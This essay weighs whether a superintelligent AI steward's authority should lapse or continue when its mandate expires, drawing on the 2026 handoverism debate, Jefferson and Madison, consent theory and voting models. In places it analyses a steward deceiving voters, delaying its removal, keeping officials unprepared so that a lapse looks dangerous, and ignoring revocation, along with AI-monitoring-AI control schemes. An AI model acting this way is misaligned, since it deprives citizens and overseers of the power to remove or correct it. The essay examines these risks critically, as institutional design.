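# Should an AI steward's authority lapse or continue when its mandate expires?

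## The two rules and why they are being discussed

An AI steward is a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task, that people have authorized to govern or to make society's largest decisions on their behalf. No AI holds such authority today. The steward's mandate is this grant of authority, which specifies what the steward may decide and when the grant expires. Suppose a steward's ten-year mandate over the national budget, the power grid and air defence expires at midnight tonight. Nobody has held a vote on renewing it, perhaps because parliament could not agree on the wording of the question, or because things were going well and nobody thought to ask.

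One possible rule is default lapse, under which the steward's authority ends on the expiry date unless people actively renew it. After that date, its instructions bind nobody. Grid operators might still follow its advice, as they might follow a consultant's, but somebody else has to sign the orders. If nobody able to do the work has taken over, there is a power vacuum.

The opposite rule is default continuation, under which the steward's authority carries on after the expiry or review date unless people actively revoke it. A steward that set the last ten annual budgets would also set the next one. The rule still has to specify how long the extension runs. If a missed vote starts a new ten-year term, people are bound by that one lapse for a decade, whereas under an open-ended mandate they can take the matter up again the next month.

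### Four questions a complete rule has to answer

The choice between lapse and continuation settles only one part of how a mandate ends. A complete rule answers four questions.

1. What happens if nobody acts? The answer is the fallback, the state of affairs that follows when people take no decision. Economists call it the reversion point, and they have shown that it can shape the outcome even when a vote does take place.
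2. Who can call the vote? It might be parliament, a court, a petition of citizens, a fixed date in the calendar, or the steward.
3. What share of the votes decides it? The renewal threshold is the share needed to extend the mandate, and the revocation threshold is the share needed to end it. Either can be a supermajority, meaning a required share above one half, such as 60 percent or two thirds.
4. Who governs the next day? Handover is the giving of governing decisions to AI systems, and handback is their return to people. A handback needs people who are ready to receive it. Some constitutions deal with the gap through a holdover, a rule that lets an office-holder stay on after the term ends until a successor is ready.

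The answers interact, so default lapse, which sounds like the stricter rule, can keep in office a steward that default continuation would remove. Suppose that in an assembly of 100 members, 45 want the steward to stay and 55 want it gone. If the mandate lapses unless 40 members vote to renew it, the steward stays. If the mandate instead continues unless a simple majority votes to revoke it, and any ten members can force a vote, the steward is removed.

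Few drafters would openly set a renewal threshold of 40 percent, but less obvious rules can also make it easy for a steward to stay. If renewal takes a majority of the votes cast and only 30 percent of the electorate turns out, a little over 15 percent of the electorate can renew the mandate. If the steward chooses the date of the vote, it can choose a time that favors renewal. A holdover with no time limit goes further, because a steward that stays until a successor is ready will stay indefinitely if nobody prepares one, even though its mandate has formally lapsed.

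Status-quo bias, a preference for the existing arrangement beyond what its merits justify, can make voters renew a mandate they would have rejected had they compared the options afresh. This can lead to inertial renewal, the repeated extension of a mandate through habit or lack of scrutiny. A steward could win five affirmative votes in this way, so requiring affirmative renewal does not guarantee an open contest.

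If a vote always takes place and everybody votes, the choice of default makes no difference. A mandate that lapses without 60 percent in favour and one that continues unless more than 40 percent vote to revoke it produce the same result every time. The results can differ when the vote never happens, when it ends in deadlock, or when many people don't vote and the rule has to determine how their absence counts.

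### The handover debate, October to December 2026

The office of AI steward does not exist, but there was more reason to work out these details in the autumn of 2026, when it emerged that many people who build AI expect something like it to be created, and that some of them want it. The view became known as handoverism, and within weeks the chief executives of the largest AI companies were publicly denying that they held it.

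Much of the argument goes back to "Against Against Handover", an essay that Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published in October. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the opening part of a newsletter series on handoverism, Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to conflate. Successionism holds that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at the cost of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverism holds that humans should keep putting their own interests first, and that those interests may be best served by giving control to aligned AIs, which reliably pursue what people want them to. Alexander finds handoverism plausible. It is a claim about means, and opponents have to answer it as one. If a trustworthy AI really would govern better, people who refuse its rule are choosing worse hospitals and more wars for themselves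 and their children.

Alexander describes several versions of handover. An illustration by Parekh gives only the names of five: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. A president usually has a fixed term and faces an election, so the name "President Claude" suggests an office that ends, but it does not specify an expiry date or a renewal vote. The fifth version, which Alexander seems to favour according to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), is much clearer on this point. Once people have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, he would tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". That instruction includes no expiry date or renewal vote, and either would make little sense, since the reason for the instruction is that the AI's judgement has become better than the voters'.

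Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, is the most widely read critic of this picture. Her essay, published on 11 November, begins with a remark by someone who builds AI at one of the large labs. This person did not prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but it was the only outcome they could foresee after superintelligence, and they thought it was better than everyone dying. Teslo asks how anybody could establish that the AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean afterwards, and at what point most of humanity would have consented. She also found it hard to get a concrete account of what handover would look like. A fixed term would address some of these concerns, since voters would decide at regular intervals whether to renew their consent. It would help less with establishing benevolence. Ten years of good government is evidence of it, but a steward that meant to deceive its voters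 would also govern well for ten years.

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of AI safety people who work outside the labs hold this view, and that the share is higher among those with central jobs inside them. The estimate is an impression from a few weeks of conversations, and it appears to include people who are resigned to a handover as well as people who welcome one. Those who are merely resigned might be glad of an expiry date.

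Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes the resigned group. In a Harvard lecture in October, he spoke against a "silent consensus" among AI companies that machines are bound to take over from people in running society. He said this belief is held "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI published the essay version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own. Ball has a commercial motive to embarrass a rival, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed the position Ball describes. Still, the remark about inevitability fits what Teslo heard from the builder in San Francisco.

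The argument reached the general press on 25 November, when Mills (2026) wrote in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, a report for the news site Axios, that some employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who described an analogy with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the machine is safer, it makes sense for people to drive far less. By the same logic, once AI is better than people at averting disasters, keeping humans in control would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong. Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including that society will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta,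 disagreed, writing that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had also opposed a gradual handover, calling it a "terrible idea".

Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". According to Castro, Amodei compared the matter to old arguments for autocracy and said that even if a central authority decided faster, speed would not justify giving up self-rule. He also said that the Axios report blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story.

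That distinction marks where stewardship starts. An AI that drives a car needs a licence, but renewing it wouldn't call for a national vote. The distinction is harder to maintain as the tasks grow. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, and he noted that the criteria could derive from human values. AI systems doing that job would be governing, whatever the job was called.

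Readers disagree about whether to believe the denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about the AI industry, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. He also thinks the Axios framing is uncharitable, because some decision-making power is bound to go to AIs and already does whenever one writes code for him.

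Mowshowitz (2026) is much more critical of the alternatives to handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he argues that every plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI either involves something worse than handover or is too unstable to last, and the one exception he knows of is not to build such systems. He tests this claim on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal that people keep control by using AI to monitor AI, with aligned systems staying far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. Mowshowitz objects that even this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz adds that most AI companies know handover is unwanted but have nothing better, so they talk of doing something democratic and hope to work out the details later.

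Those details would include the four questions, which hardly anybody in the debate has taken up. Participants mostly argue about whether to hand authority to AI at all, rather than how a mandate would end. Specific designs for an expiring mandate do exist, but most come from outside this debate. One reason for the neglect may be that both camps tend to picture handover as permanent, which is harmless in the case of Alexander's "God" but much of the problem for Teslo. Another may be that many participants expect no formal grant. If companies and ministries gradually delegate more decisions to AI, there is no expiry date for either rule to apply to. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a version of this in which people stop understanding the finance and politics around them. Such a population could vote to revoke AI's authority and then have nobody competent to govern.

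In March 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished two kinds of handoff, as *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* recounts. In a decision-handoff, AIs make decisions autonomously, whether or not anyone has formally agreed to it. In a trust-handoff, AIs could turn against people, and people are trusting them not to. A mandate with an expiry date is a decision-handoff by design. If people have made the trust-handoff too, the steward will leave office when the mandate expires only if it is willing to, however the mandate is worded. But the wording does affect when people would notice a breach. If authority lapses by default, a steward that still gives orders after that date is openly in breach. If authority continues by default, the same orders are lawful, and a breach comes to light only if people manage to call and win a vote to end the steward's authority and it keeps giving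 orders.

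## Political arguments about consent and silence

In 1789 and 1790, Thomas Jefferson and James Madison argued over whether constitutions and laws should lapse or continue. Jefferson was then the American minister in Paris, where the French were drafting a constitution. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter dated 6 September 1789, he argued that one generation has no right to bind the next, and that every constitution and every law therefore expires after 19 years.

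### Jefferson's 19 years

Jefferson began with a principle he took to be self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and take its produce without owning it outright, so somebody with the usufruct of an orchard may eat the apples but may not sell the land. Jefferson inferred that nobody has a natural right to leave debts attached to land, because one person could then spend the income of several future generations. He reasoned that what holds for each member of a society holds for all of them together, so a whole generation has no such right either. The principle was less novel than Jefferson suggested, and Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, describes it as a cliché by Jefferson's day.

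To turn the principle into a time limit, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die on the same day 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves and their land for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he needed a term that would be the same whenever people made the law. He chose the time it takes for a majority of the adults then alive to die. He worked from a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon and imagined a society with that many births every year. It would have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21, and half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that enforcing a law for longer is "an act of force, and not of right", because the majority that passed it is gone.

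The figure depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to 82, it would take about 30 years for half of today's adults to die, so the same reasoning would allow a steward's mandate to run for 30 years and give no reason to prefer ten. The figure also picks out one day in a gradual process. Somebody who turned 21 a year after the law passed has lived under it for 18 years without being asked to consent, and their nineteenth year under it is no different. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had seen this difficulty four decades earlier, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He granted that if human generations came and went all at once, like "silk-worms and butterflies", each could choose its government afresh. But because people are born and die every hour, he thought the young have to conform to the constitution they find, or government would never be stable.

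The argument is stronger against an office that could last forever. Human rulers die and dynasties end when there are no heirs, but an AI steward could remain in office indefinitely. A mandate without an expiry date could therefore outlast everyone who voted for it.

### Why Jefferson thought repeal was not enough

Jefferson's second argument does not rely on mortality tables. He expected the objection that the next generation can always repeal a law, and so is as free as if the law had expired. He replied first that anyone who offers repeal as an equivalent has already admitted that the next generation has a right to that freedom. He then argued that repeal is not equivalent, because no government is so well designed that a majority can always get its way fairly and without obstruction. The people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and various checks stand in the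 way of every proposal. Factions take over the public councils, bribery corrupts them, and representatives follow their private interests. He concluded that people can control a law more easily if it has an expiry date than if they have to repeal it.

People trying to remove a steward would face each of these obstacles, and a few might be worse. The people who gain most from its decisions will be organized, while those who lose a little may not know how many others feel the same. If the steward also runs the systems through which citizens petition parliament, or advises the committee that sets parliament's timetable, it has means of delay that no eighteenth-century faction had. It would not have to be hostile to use them, because a steward that sincerely expects its removal to cause harm would have a reason to slow the process down.

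Jefferson did not explain why a parliament that cannot pass a repeal would be able to pass a renewal, which faces the same factions and checks.

### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, Madison called the central idea of Jefferson's letter a great one but doubted that it could work. He conceded that obstacles to legislation make a power of repeal a weaker protection against oppression than a regular chance to reject a law. But the same obstacles, he wrote, make the regular chance to reject a weak protection against anarchy. Suppose any 40 members of a 100-member parliament can block a bill. If the steward continues by default, 40 members can keep it in office against the wishes of the other 60, which is the kind of problem Jefferson had in mind. If its mandate lapses by default, 40 can end it against the wishes of the other 60, which is the kind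 Madison had in mind.

Madison sorted public acts into three classes: constitutions, laws that contain binding commitments such as debts, and ordinary laws. He had three worries about constitutions that expire. Frequent revision would deprive a government of the respect that comes with age, which he thought useful even to a very rational government. Periodic renewal would create factions that might not otherwise exist. A government that ended on a fixed date unless the people acted to renew it would risk an interregnum, a period with no lawful government.

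The loss of respect is a poor argument for letting a steward continue, since unearned reverence is much of what its critics fear. The worry about factions is stronger, because a known expiry date gives opponents something to organize around and foreign governments something to exploit. Yet some agitation is the scrutiny that an expiry date is supposed to produce, and renewal by inertia would be a worse sign. The interregnum is the most serious objection, and a steward makes it worse. A country whose constitution expired in 1809 would still have had magistrates, farmers and local militias who knew their jobs, whereas a country whose steward's mandate expires may have nobody who can balance the grid. Hume feared such a gap so much that he thought wise people would want a general with an obedient army to seize power quickly.

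Madison's objections to the expiry of ordinary laws concern property. Most property rights rest on such laws, so the rights would vanish unless legislators renewed the laws in time, and people who wanted the old arrangement restored would fight those who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work and reward the shrewdest speculators. These objections are convincing against Jefferson's proposal, under which every law expires. But a steward's mandate can expire while its past acts stay valid. Its successor would inherit the land titles, permits and contracts it issued, as a new government inherits those of the old one. Some uncertainty would remain, because investors in a power station would not know what the next authority would charge for a connection.

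Madison argued that the living owe a debt for improvements the dead have left them, and that people may borrow for the benefit of posterity, as when they repel a conquest. The law professor Ilan Wurman makes a similar argument in *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, a short video lecture for the Federalist Society, where he presents the Constitution itself as an improvement that puts those who benefit from it in debt. An opinion writer for the website Resilience took Jefferson's side in 2024, arguing that American politicians overlook his reasoning about binding later generations. Wurman's point is a good argument against letting a working constitution expire on a date calculated from mortality tables, but it does little to justify keeping a steward in office. If a steward has built excellent hospitals, people may owe it thanks and ought to honour the contracts it signed to build them, but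 they don't owe it another ten years in office.

Jefferson moved some way towards Madison's position. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Samuel Kercheval*, written in July 1816, he no longer proposed that constitutions expire. He asked that each one provide a "solemn opportunity" for revision every 19 or 20 years, and he thought it better to tolerate moderate imperfections than to correct them constantly. Constitutions would therefore continue by default, subject to a compulsory review. He now thought "the real difficulty" was collecting the people's voice, since few would travel to a county meeting. He proposed dividing counties into small wards, whose mayors would take a yes or no from every member and pass the count upwards. By 1823 he accepted that it was more convenient to let old laws stand on implied assent until a majority repealed them, though he insisted that this did not reduce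 the majority's right to repeal them.

### When silence counts as assent

Madison thought only the doctrine of tacit assent could avoid the difficulties of expiry. It holds that people may assent to established laws without saying so, and that one may infer their assent "where no positive dissent appears". He admitted that the doctrine was dangerous but thought wise institutions could contain the danger more easily than they could solve the problems of expiry. He also argued that majority rule itself depends on tacit assent, because a majority binds a minority only if everybody has accepted majority rule, and nobody asks young people to accept it when they come of age. Without tacit assent, each newcomer would have to accept majority rule expressly, or society would have to pass every law again unanimously. So a defender of default lapse also relies on tacit assent whenever a renewal that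 passes with 55 percent binds the other 45 percent.

In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke held that a father cannot bind his children by any agreement, so each person's obligation to obey has to rest on their own consent. He thought anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even a lodger who stays for a week or a traveller on the highway, tacitly consents to obey it. That obligation lasts only as long as the enjoyment, so someone who gives up their land may join another commonwealth or start a new one in an empty place. Living quietly under a government's protection does not by itself make a person a member for life.

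The argument that people consent to a government by staying under it depends on their freedom to leave. A steward could remove that freedom without closing any borders. If one steward governed all of humanity, or if every country had handed its government to a similar system, there would be nowhere else to go. Hume thought the freedom was mostly imaginary even in his own time. He argued that a poor artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages cannot choose to emigrate. He compared the claim that such a person consents by staying to the claim that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea. Hume allowed implied consent only where people think the matter depends on their choice. He also imagined a usurper who keeps such strict discipline that nobody openly objects for ten or twelve years, although the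 people detest him. A decade without protest under a steward would likewise be poor evidence that people had consented to it.

In 1976 the philosopher A. John Simmons set out a more exact test of when silence amounts to consent. In his example, which T. R. Edward recounts, a chairman ends a board meeting by moving the next one to Tuesday at 8 am and asking for objections. Nobody speaks, and Simmons counts their silence as consent because the board members know that the chairman is asking for it, have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to object and when the period ends. IAPSS's *Tacit Consent, Individual Will and Political Obligation* quotes two further conditions, that objecting must be reasonably easy and that its consequences must not be extremely harmful to the person who objects. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, an online summary, repeats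 his example of a breach, a board whose members can object only by cutting off an arm at the elbow.

A rule of default continuation could meet the conditions about notice and timing by opening a 60-day window every year in which citizens may demand a vote, and telling them about it. An open-ended right to revoke at any moment would meet them less well, because it sets no deadline after which silence counts as consent. Ease of objection depends on details such as how many signatures a petition needs. Experiments on default options show that even small amounts of effort keep people from acting, so a demanding petition would make silence nearly meaningless. The condition about harm is the hardest to meet. If revoking the mandate would shut down the power grid for a month, citizens who say nothing are in much the same position as the board members who could object only by cutting off an arm.

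Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, tries to defend tacit consent by dropping Locke's emphasis on residence and defining it as the absence of active dissent. This answers Hume's ship objection, because a passenger can object without jumping overboard. Simmons's conditions are still needed, since people may not dissent because they are content or because they think objecting is dangerous or useless, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

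In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepts silence as tacit consent to old laws, because the people could have repealed them and did not (*The Death of the Body Politic*). But in a later chapter, *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, he warns that rulers take advantage of "a silence he does not allow to be broken", as the decemvirs of early Rome did when they forbade the assemblies to meet. A steward, like a ruler and unlike an old law, can ban meetings, so its citizens' silence deserves Rousseau's suspicion even if silence about an old law does not.

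### What a compulsory vote adds

Even if silence is poor evidence of consent, requiring a vote may not solve the problem, because a yes vote can be ambiguous too. Suppose a citizen would rate human government 20 points above the steward if both were ready to start tomorrow, but expects blackouts and confusion during the changeover to do 30 points of harm. This citizen votes to renew because losing the steward would leave them 10 points worse off. The vote is sincere, but the reason for it is the harm of the changeover. Powell, a libertarian writer, compares such voters to somebody who gives a mugger their wallet because every other option is worse. He adds that if voting and not voting both count as consent, there is no way to refuse it.

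Now suppose the citizen would lose only 10 points from the changeover. The citizen would vote no in a compulsory vote. Under default continuation, if the citizen would lose another 15 points in effort and risk by getting a vote called, the citizen would stay silent, and Madison would count the silence as assent. A compulsory vote removes the loss from getting a vote called but not the loss from the changeover.

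A vote to extend a steward's mandate gives it legal authority because the rules require one, much as a signature makes a contract valid. But the vote does not make people willing to be governed by the steward if they weren't already, least of all those who voted no. It does show opponents how many others agree with them. Hume thought usurpers were safe because their opponents did not know one another's intentions, and a secret ballot ends that ignorance even when the opponents lose. With this in mind, Rousseau proposed periodic assemblies that needed no summons, so a ruler could not stop one without openly breaking the law. Each would open with separate votes on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it in the hands of those now in charge. For a steward, the questions would be whether an AI should govern at all and whether this one should. If a ballot combined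 them, people who wanted a different steward would have to choose between keeping the present one and giving up on stewards altogether.

### Freedom from unchecked power

Some philosophers would say that consent is the wrong test. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines freedom as non-domination. On this account, a person is unfree when somebody else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. The slave of a kindly master may go for years without a harsh order and still live at the master's discretion. Pettit requires that people be able to effectively contest what their government does, and he gives less importance to their original consent.

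On Pettit's view, ten excellent years under a steward that nobody could remove would be ten years of domination. This does not by itself favor either lapse or continuation. A mandate that lapses every ten years may leave people with no control during the years between. A mandate that continues until revoked, with a vote whenever a tenth of the electorate demands one, gives them a check every month, provided that the revocation threshold is low enough to reach. If a lapse left no one in authority, people would also be exposed to the unchecked power of whoever took over first. Pettit's test counts most strongly against a steward that could ignore the result of a vote. People who had handed power to such a steward would live at its discretion under either rule, even if it always obeyed them.

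### Who bears the burden, and the cost of ending authority

Jefferson would make the supporters of an existing authority justify its extension, and Madison would make its opponents justify ending it. Courts commonly place the burden of proof on the side with better access to the evidence, or on the side that a mistake would harm less. The first consideration puts the burden on the steward's side, because the steward knows its own record better than anybody. Its supporters can also organize a vote more easily than scattered opponents can. Rousseau would add that rulers are the people's officers and have no right to argue about the terms of their employment.

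The second consideration depends on what the steward does. If a country lets a mandate over the budget lapse by mistake, it can use last year's figures and restore the mandate a month later. If it wrongly continues the mandate, it may later be unable to take the power back. That favours default lapse for the budget. With air defence, a mistaken lapse of a single night might do irreparable harm, so a strictly limited holdover would be easier to defend. The rules also determine who has to get a vote held and who has to win it. A fixed date for the vote removes the first burden, and the voting threshold assigns the second.

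Jefferson's rule of default lapse is safe only if a mandate that people want will be renewed in time, or if they can survive the gap when it isn't. He could assume this about most laws of 1789. Madison's rule of default continuation is legitimate only if people can revoke a mandate without great risk, because otherwise their silence doesn't show consent. He was counting on "wise plans of Government" to keep revocation safe. Both rules therefore require that people be able to end the steward's authority without severe harm. If ending it would cause weeks of blackouts, voters under default lapse will renew out of fear, and citizens under default continuation will keep quiet for the same reason. The harm will also tend to grow the longer the steward governs, because experienced officials retire and nobody trains to replace them. Under either rule, somebody has to keep paying grid operators and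 budget staff who will spend most of their careers with nothing to run.

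## Formal models of when the default changes the outcome

The default does not change the outcome if everybody votes, the vote is certain to take place, and a simple majority decides it. Barring an exact tie, a steward that would win a renewal vote would also survive a revocation vote. Jefferson and Madison, by contrast, both assumed that the default would change which laws and governments survived.

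A single body also has to make the decision, and the voters have to face the same question under both rules. When any of these conditions fails, the default can decide the outcome.

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen makes a similar point about statutes. A law with an expiry date differs formally from a permanent law only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. He thinks this difference matters a great deal in practice because getting a legislature to act takes so much effort.

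### Thresholds above half

Under supermajority rules, the default can change the outcome even when everyone votes. If renewal and revocation each need two thirds of the vote and 55 percent of voters support the steward, neither can pass. The steward then leaves if the default is lapse and stays if it is continuation. The default determines the outcome whenever support is between one third and two thirds.

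The width of this range is the sum of the two thresholds minus one. If both thresholds are 60 percent, the default decides when support is between 40 and 60 percent. If both are simple majorities, the range disappears. A drafter who thinks keeping a steward and removing one are equally serious decisions might set both thresholds at two thirds without noticing that this leaves every close case to the default.

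Within the range, either lapse or continuation can defeat a majority. Jefferson saw this danger in continuation, and Madison saw it in lapse. How high the thresholds should be depends partly on which of the two would do more harm.

### People who do not vote

If some people do not vote, the rules must specify whether the threshold is a share of the votes cast or of the whole electorate. Suppose 40 percent of the electorate vote for the steward, 30 percent vote against it, and 30 percent do not vote. If a decision needs a majority of the votes cast, the steward stays whether the default is lapse or continuation. If it needs a majority of the whole electorate, the 40 percent cannot renew the mandate and the 30 percent cannot revoke it, so the steward leaves under default lapse and stays under default continuation. The second threshold in effect counts everyone who does not vote as a vote for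 the default.

A quorum, a minimum turnout for a valid vote, gives some people a reason to stay home. Suppose that half the electorate must take part, and that 45 percent want to renew the mandate while 30 percent want it to end. Renewal passes if both groups vote, but if the opponents boycott, turnout is 45 percent, the result is void, and the mandate lapses. If the mandate instead continues by default, the steward's supporters can use the same tactic. By staying home, 30 percent of the electorate can block a revocation that 45 percent want.

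### Bodies that can each block a decision

In many countries a law needs the consent of several bodies, such as two chambers and a president. Any one of them can end a steward's authority by refusing to renew it if the default is lapse, or keep the steward in office by refusing to revoke its mandate if the default is continuation.

In the First U.S. Congress, members debated whether the Impost Act, a tariff law, should have an expiry date. Some thought the date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. According to Gersen, Elbridge Gerry replied that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. Madison proposed the expiry clause and won the vote, arguing that a revenue law of unlimited duration offended republican principles. Less than a year later, he defended tacit assent against Jefferson.

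The default decides the outcome more often when more bodies must agree. Suppose each body independently has a 70 percent chance of wanting the steward to stay. With one body, the default never decides. With two, it decides the 42 percent of cases in which they disagree. With three, all favour renewal 34 percent of the time and all favour revocation about 3 percent of the time, so the default decides the other 63 percent. Real bodies rarely decide independently, because the same parties usually sit in all of them, and the more closely they agree, the less often the default decides.

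*The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015), an article in the *Iowa Law Review*, treats the expectation that a law will be renewed as just as important as the renewal itself. For a steward, such an expectation could be self-fulfilling. If ministries are confident that every voting body will consent to renewal, they may dismiss the officials who could have taken over. By the time of the vote, a body that had meant to refuse could find refusal too dangerous.

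### The cost of getting a decision

Even a large majority may leave the default in place if changing it takes more effort than each member thinks it is worth. Gersen divides the effort of lawmaking into enacting a law and maintaining it, which includes fighting off attempts to repeal or amend it. A permanent law takes a lot of effort to enact once and some effort to maintain every year after. A temporary law is usually easier to enact, because less is at stake, but its supporters have to work again to renew it. He concludes that neither kind of law always takes more effort overall. But he thinks it is almost certainly easier to block a repeal than to pass a new law, so supporters of an existing law have an advantage under default continuation that they lose under default lapse.

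An expiry date also affects how hard people fight a law before it expires. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to spend money on repealing it in the second year, when they can wait and block its renewal. Opponents of a ten-year law are likely to act at first as if it were permanent. A short mandate could therefore reduce scrutiny of a steward during its term. If the steward governed badly in the first year of a three-year mandate, its critics might wait for the mandate to expire, whereas critics of an open-ended mandate would have no expiry date to wait for.

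The default also changes how much supporters spend. Consider a contractor who earns 1 million dollars a year because of the steward's decisions and values each year's income 10 percent less than the income of the year before. An open-ended mandate that nobody ever revokes is worth 10 million dollars to this contractor. A ten-year mandate that is certain to end is worth about 6.5 million, so the contractor would pay less to get it passed. A good chance of renewal raises the value again, and the contractor would have a reason to lobby at each renewal.

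An expiry date also has the advantage of putting the matter on the agenda. Christine DeGregorio's 1992 study of congressional committees, which Gersen cites, found that expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of committee chairs. A chair cannot easily avoid a subject when an important law on it is about to expire.

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that legislators know more at the second vote than at the first. Venture capitalists similarly fund a new company in stages so that they can abandon it if it performs badly. Gersen adds that repeated votes encourage lobbyists to be honest, because legislators can punish those who misled them last time. Both arguments apply to a steward whose performance people can judge. The honesty argument is weaker for a superintelligent AI, because legislators can punish only the deceptions they discover.

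More information also helps only if legislators use it. Gersen reports that Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Congress let other tax breaks expire, so it does not renew everything automatically. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical, arguing that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

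A renewal vote is also a weak source of information because, after ten years, voters know a lot about government by the steward and very little about how well humans would govern now. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, warns that deference to existing arrangements can prevent a society from learning the merits of the alternatives. He explores a remedy in which a society tries different policies side by side and adjusts the mix as it learns. For example, a country could leave a few provinces under human government and compare them with the rest before each vote. Without a comparison of this kind, voters would know too little about the alternative, whether the default is lapse or continuation.

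### Who drafts the question

The argument so far has treated renewal as a yes-or-no choice and left out the author of the new mandate, who can ask for more authority than most voters would like. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much more a proposer can get. In their model, an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level already set by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass and knows what every voter wants. The vote is held only once, and every voter takes part.

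The model can be applied to a steward whose authority ranges from 0, where it decides nothing, to 10, where it decides everything. In this example, the median voter wants the level to be 3, with as many voters wanting more as wanting less. For simplicity, the example assumes that voters dislike authority above their preferred level exactly as much as authority the same distance below it.

If the median voter's ideal is 3 and the fallback is 0, rejecting the proposal leaves this voter three steps from the ideal. A proposal of 6 is also three steps away, so it is just acceptable and gets a majority. If the fallback is 2, rejection leaves the voter only one step from the ideal, so the highest proposal that passes is 4. As long as the fallback is below 3, the highest proposal that passes is 6 minus the fallback.

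| Fallback | Authority after the vote | Distance from the median voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |

The last row describes default continuation for a steward that already has an authority of 5. No majority would vote for more, and an author who wants the steward to have as much authority as possible will not propose less, so it stays at 5. Under default lapse, the steward's authority would fall to 0 without a renewal, and the author could use that threat to get a majority to vote for 6, so an expiry date intended to restrain the steward would increase its authority.

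The effect is larger if the lapse itself does harm. Suppose it would cause blackouts that the median voter considers as bad as being two steps further from the ideal. Rejection is then as bad as being five steps from the ideal, so a proposal of 8 passes. The prospect of a disastrous lapse therefore helps whoever drafts the renewal. If the steward or its reliable allies drafted it, the steward would gain from leaving the human authorities unprepared for a lapse.

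Romer and Rosenthal drew a similar conclusion about American law. A 1976 US Senate bill proposed that Congress review and reauthorize federal programmes at least every five years to get rid of wasteful ones. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that this could strengthen the agencies running programmes that people could not do without. They argued that a fallback budget above zero would restrain spending more effectively as long as the agencies controlled the proposals. Gersen, by contrast, says that temporary laws strengthen Congress relative to the agencies. The disagreement is mostly about whether legislators or the agency write the renewal, since an expiry date gives power to whoever does.

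A proposer with moderate aims does less damage. A lecture handout by Lupia (2004), which works through numerical examples of the model, lists closer interests between the two sides as one thing that improves the outcome. For example, a parliamentary committee that wants the steward to have 4 will propose 4 whether the fallback is 0, 1 or 2. Open competition also helps, because when anybody can put a rival text to the vote, a proposal of 6 will lose to a proposal of 3.

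Romer and Rosenthal assumed that voters know exactly what the proposal contains. In a model of ballot measures by the political scientist Arthur Lupia (1992), voters are uncertain about this. He found conditions under which they choose only between the fallback and the favourite policy of the proposal's author, because the author has little reason to moderate a proposal if voters cannot see that it is moderate. A renewal bill that ran to thousands of pages would leave voters similarly uncertain, and raising the fallback from 0 to 2 would no longer ensure that the author stopped at 4.

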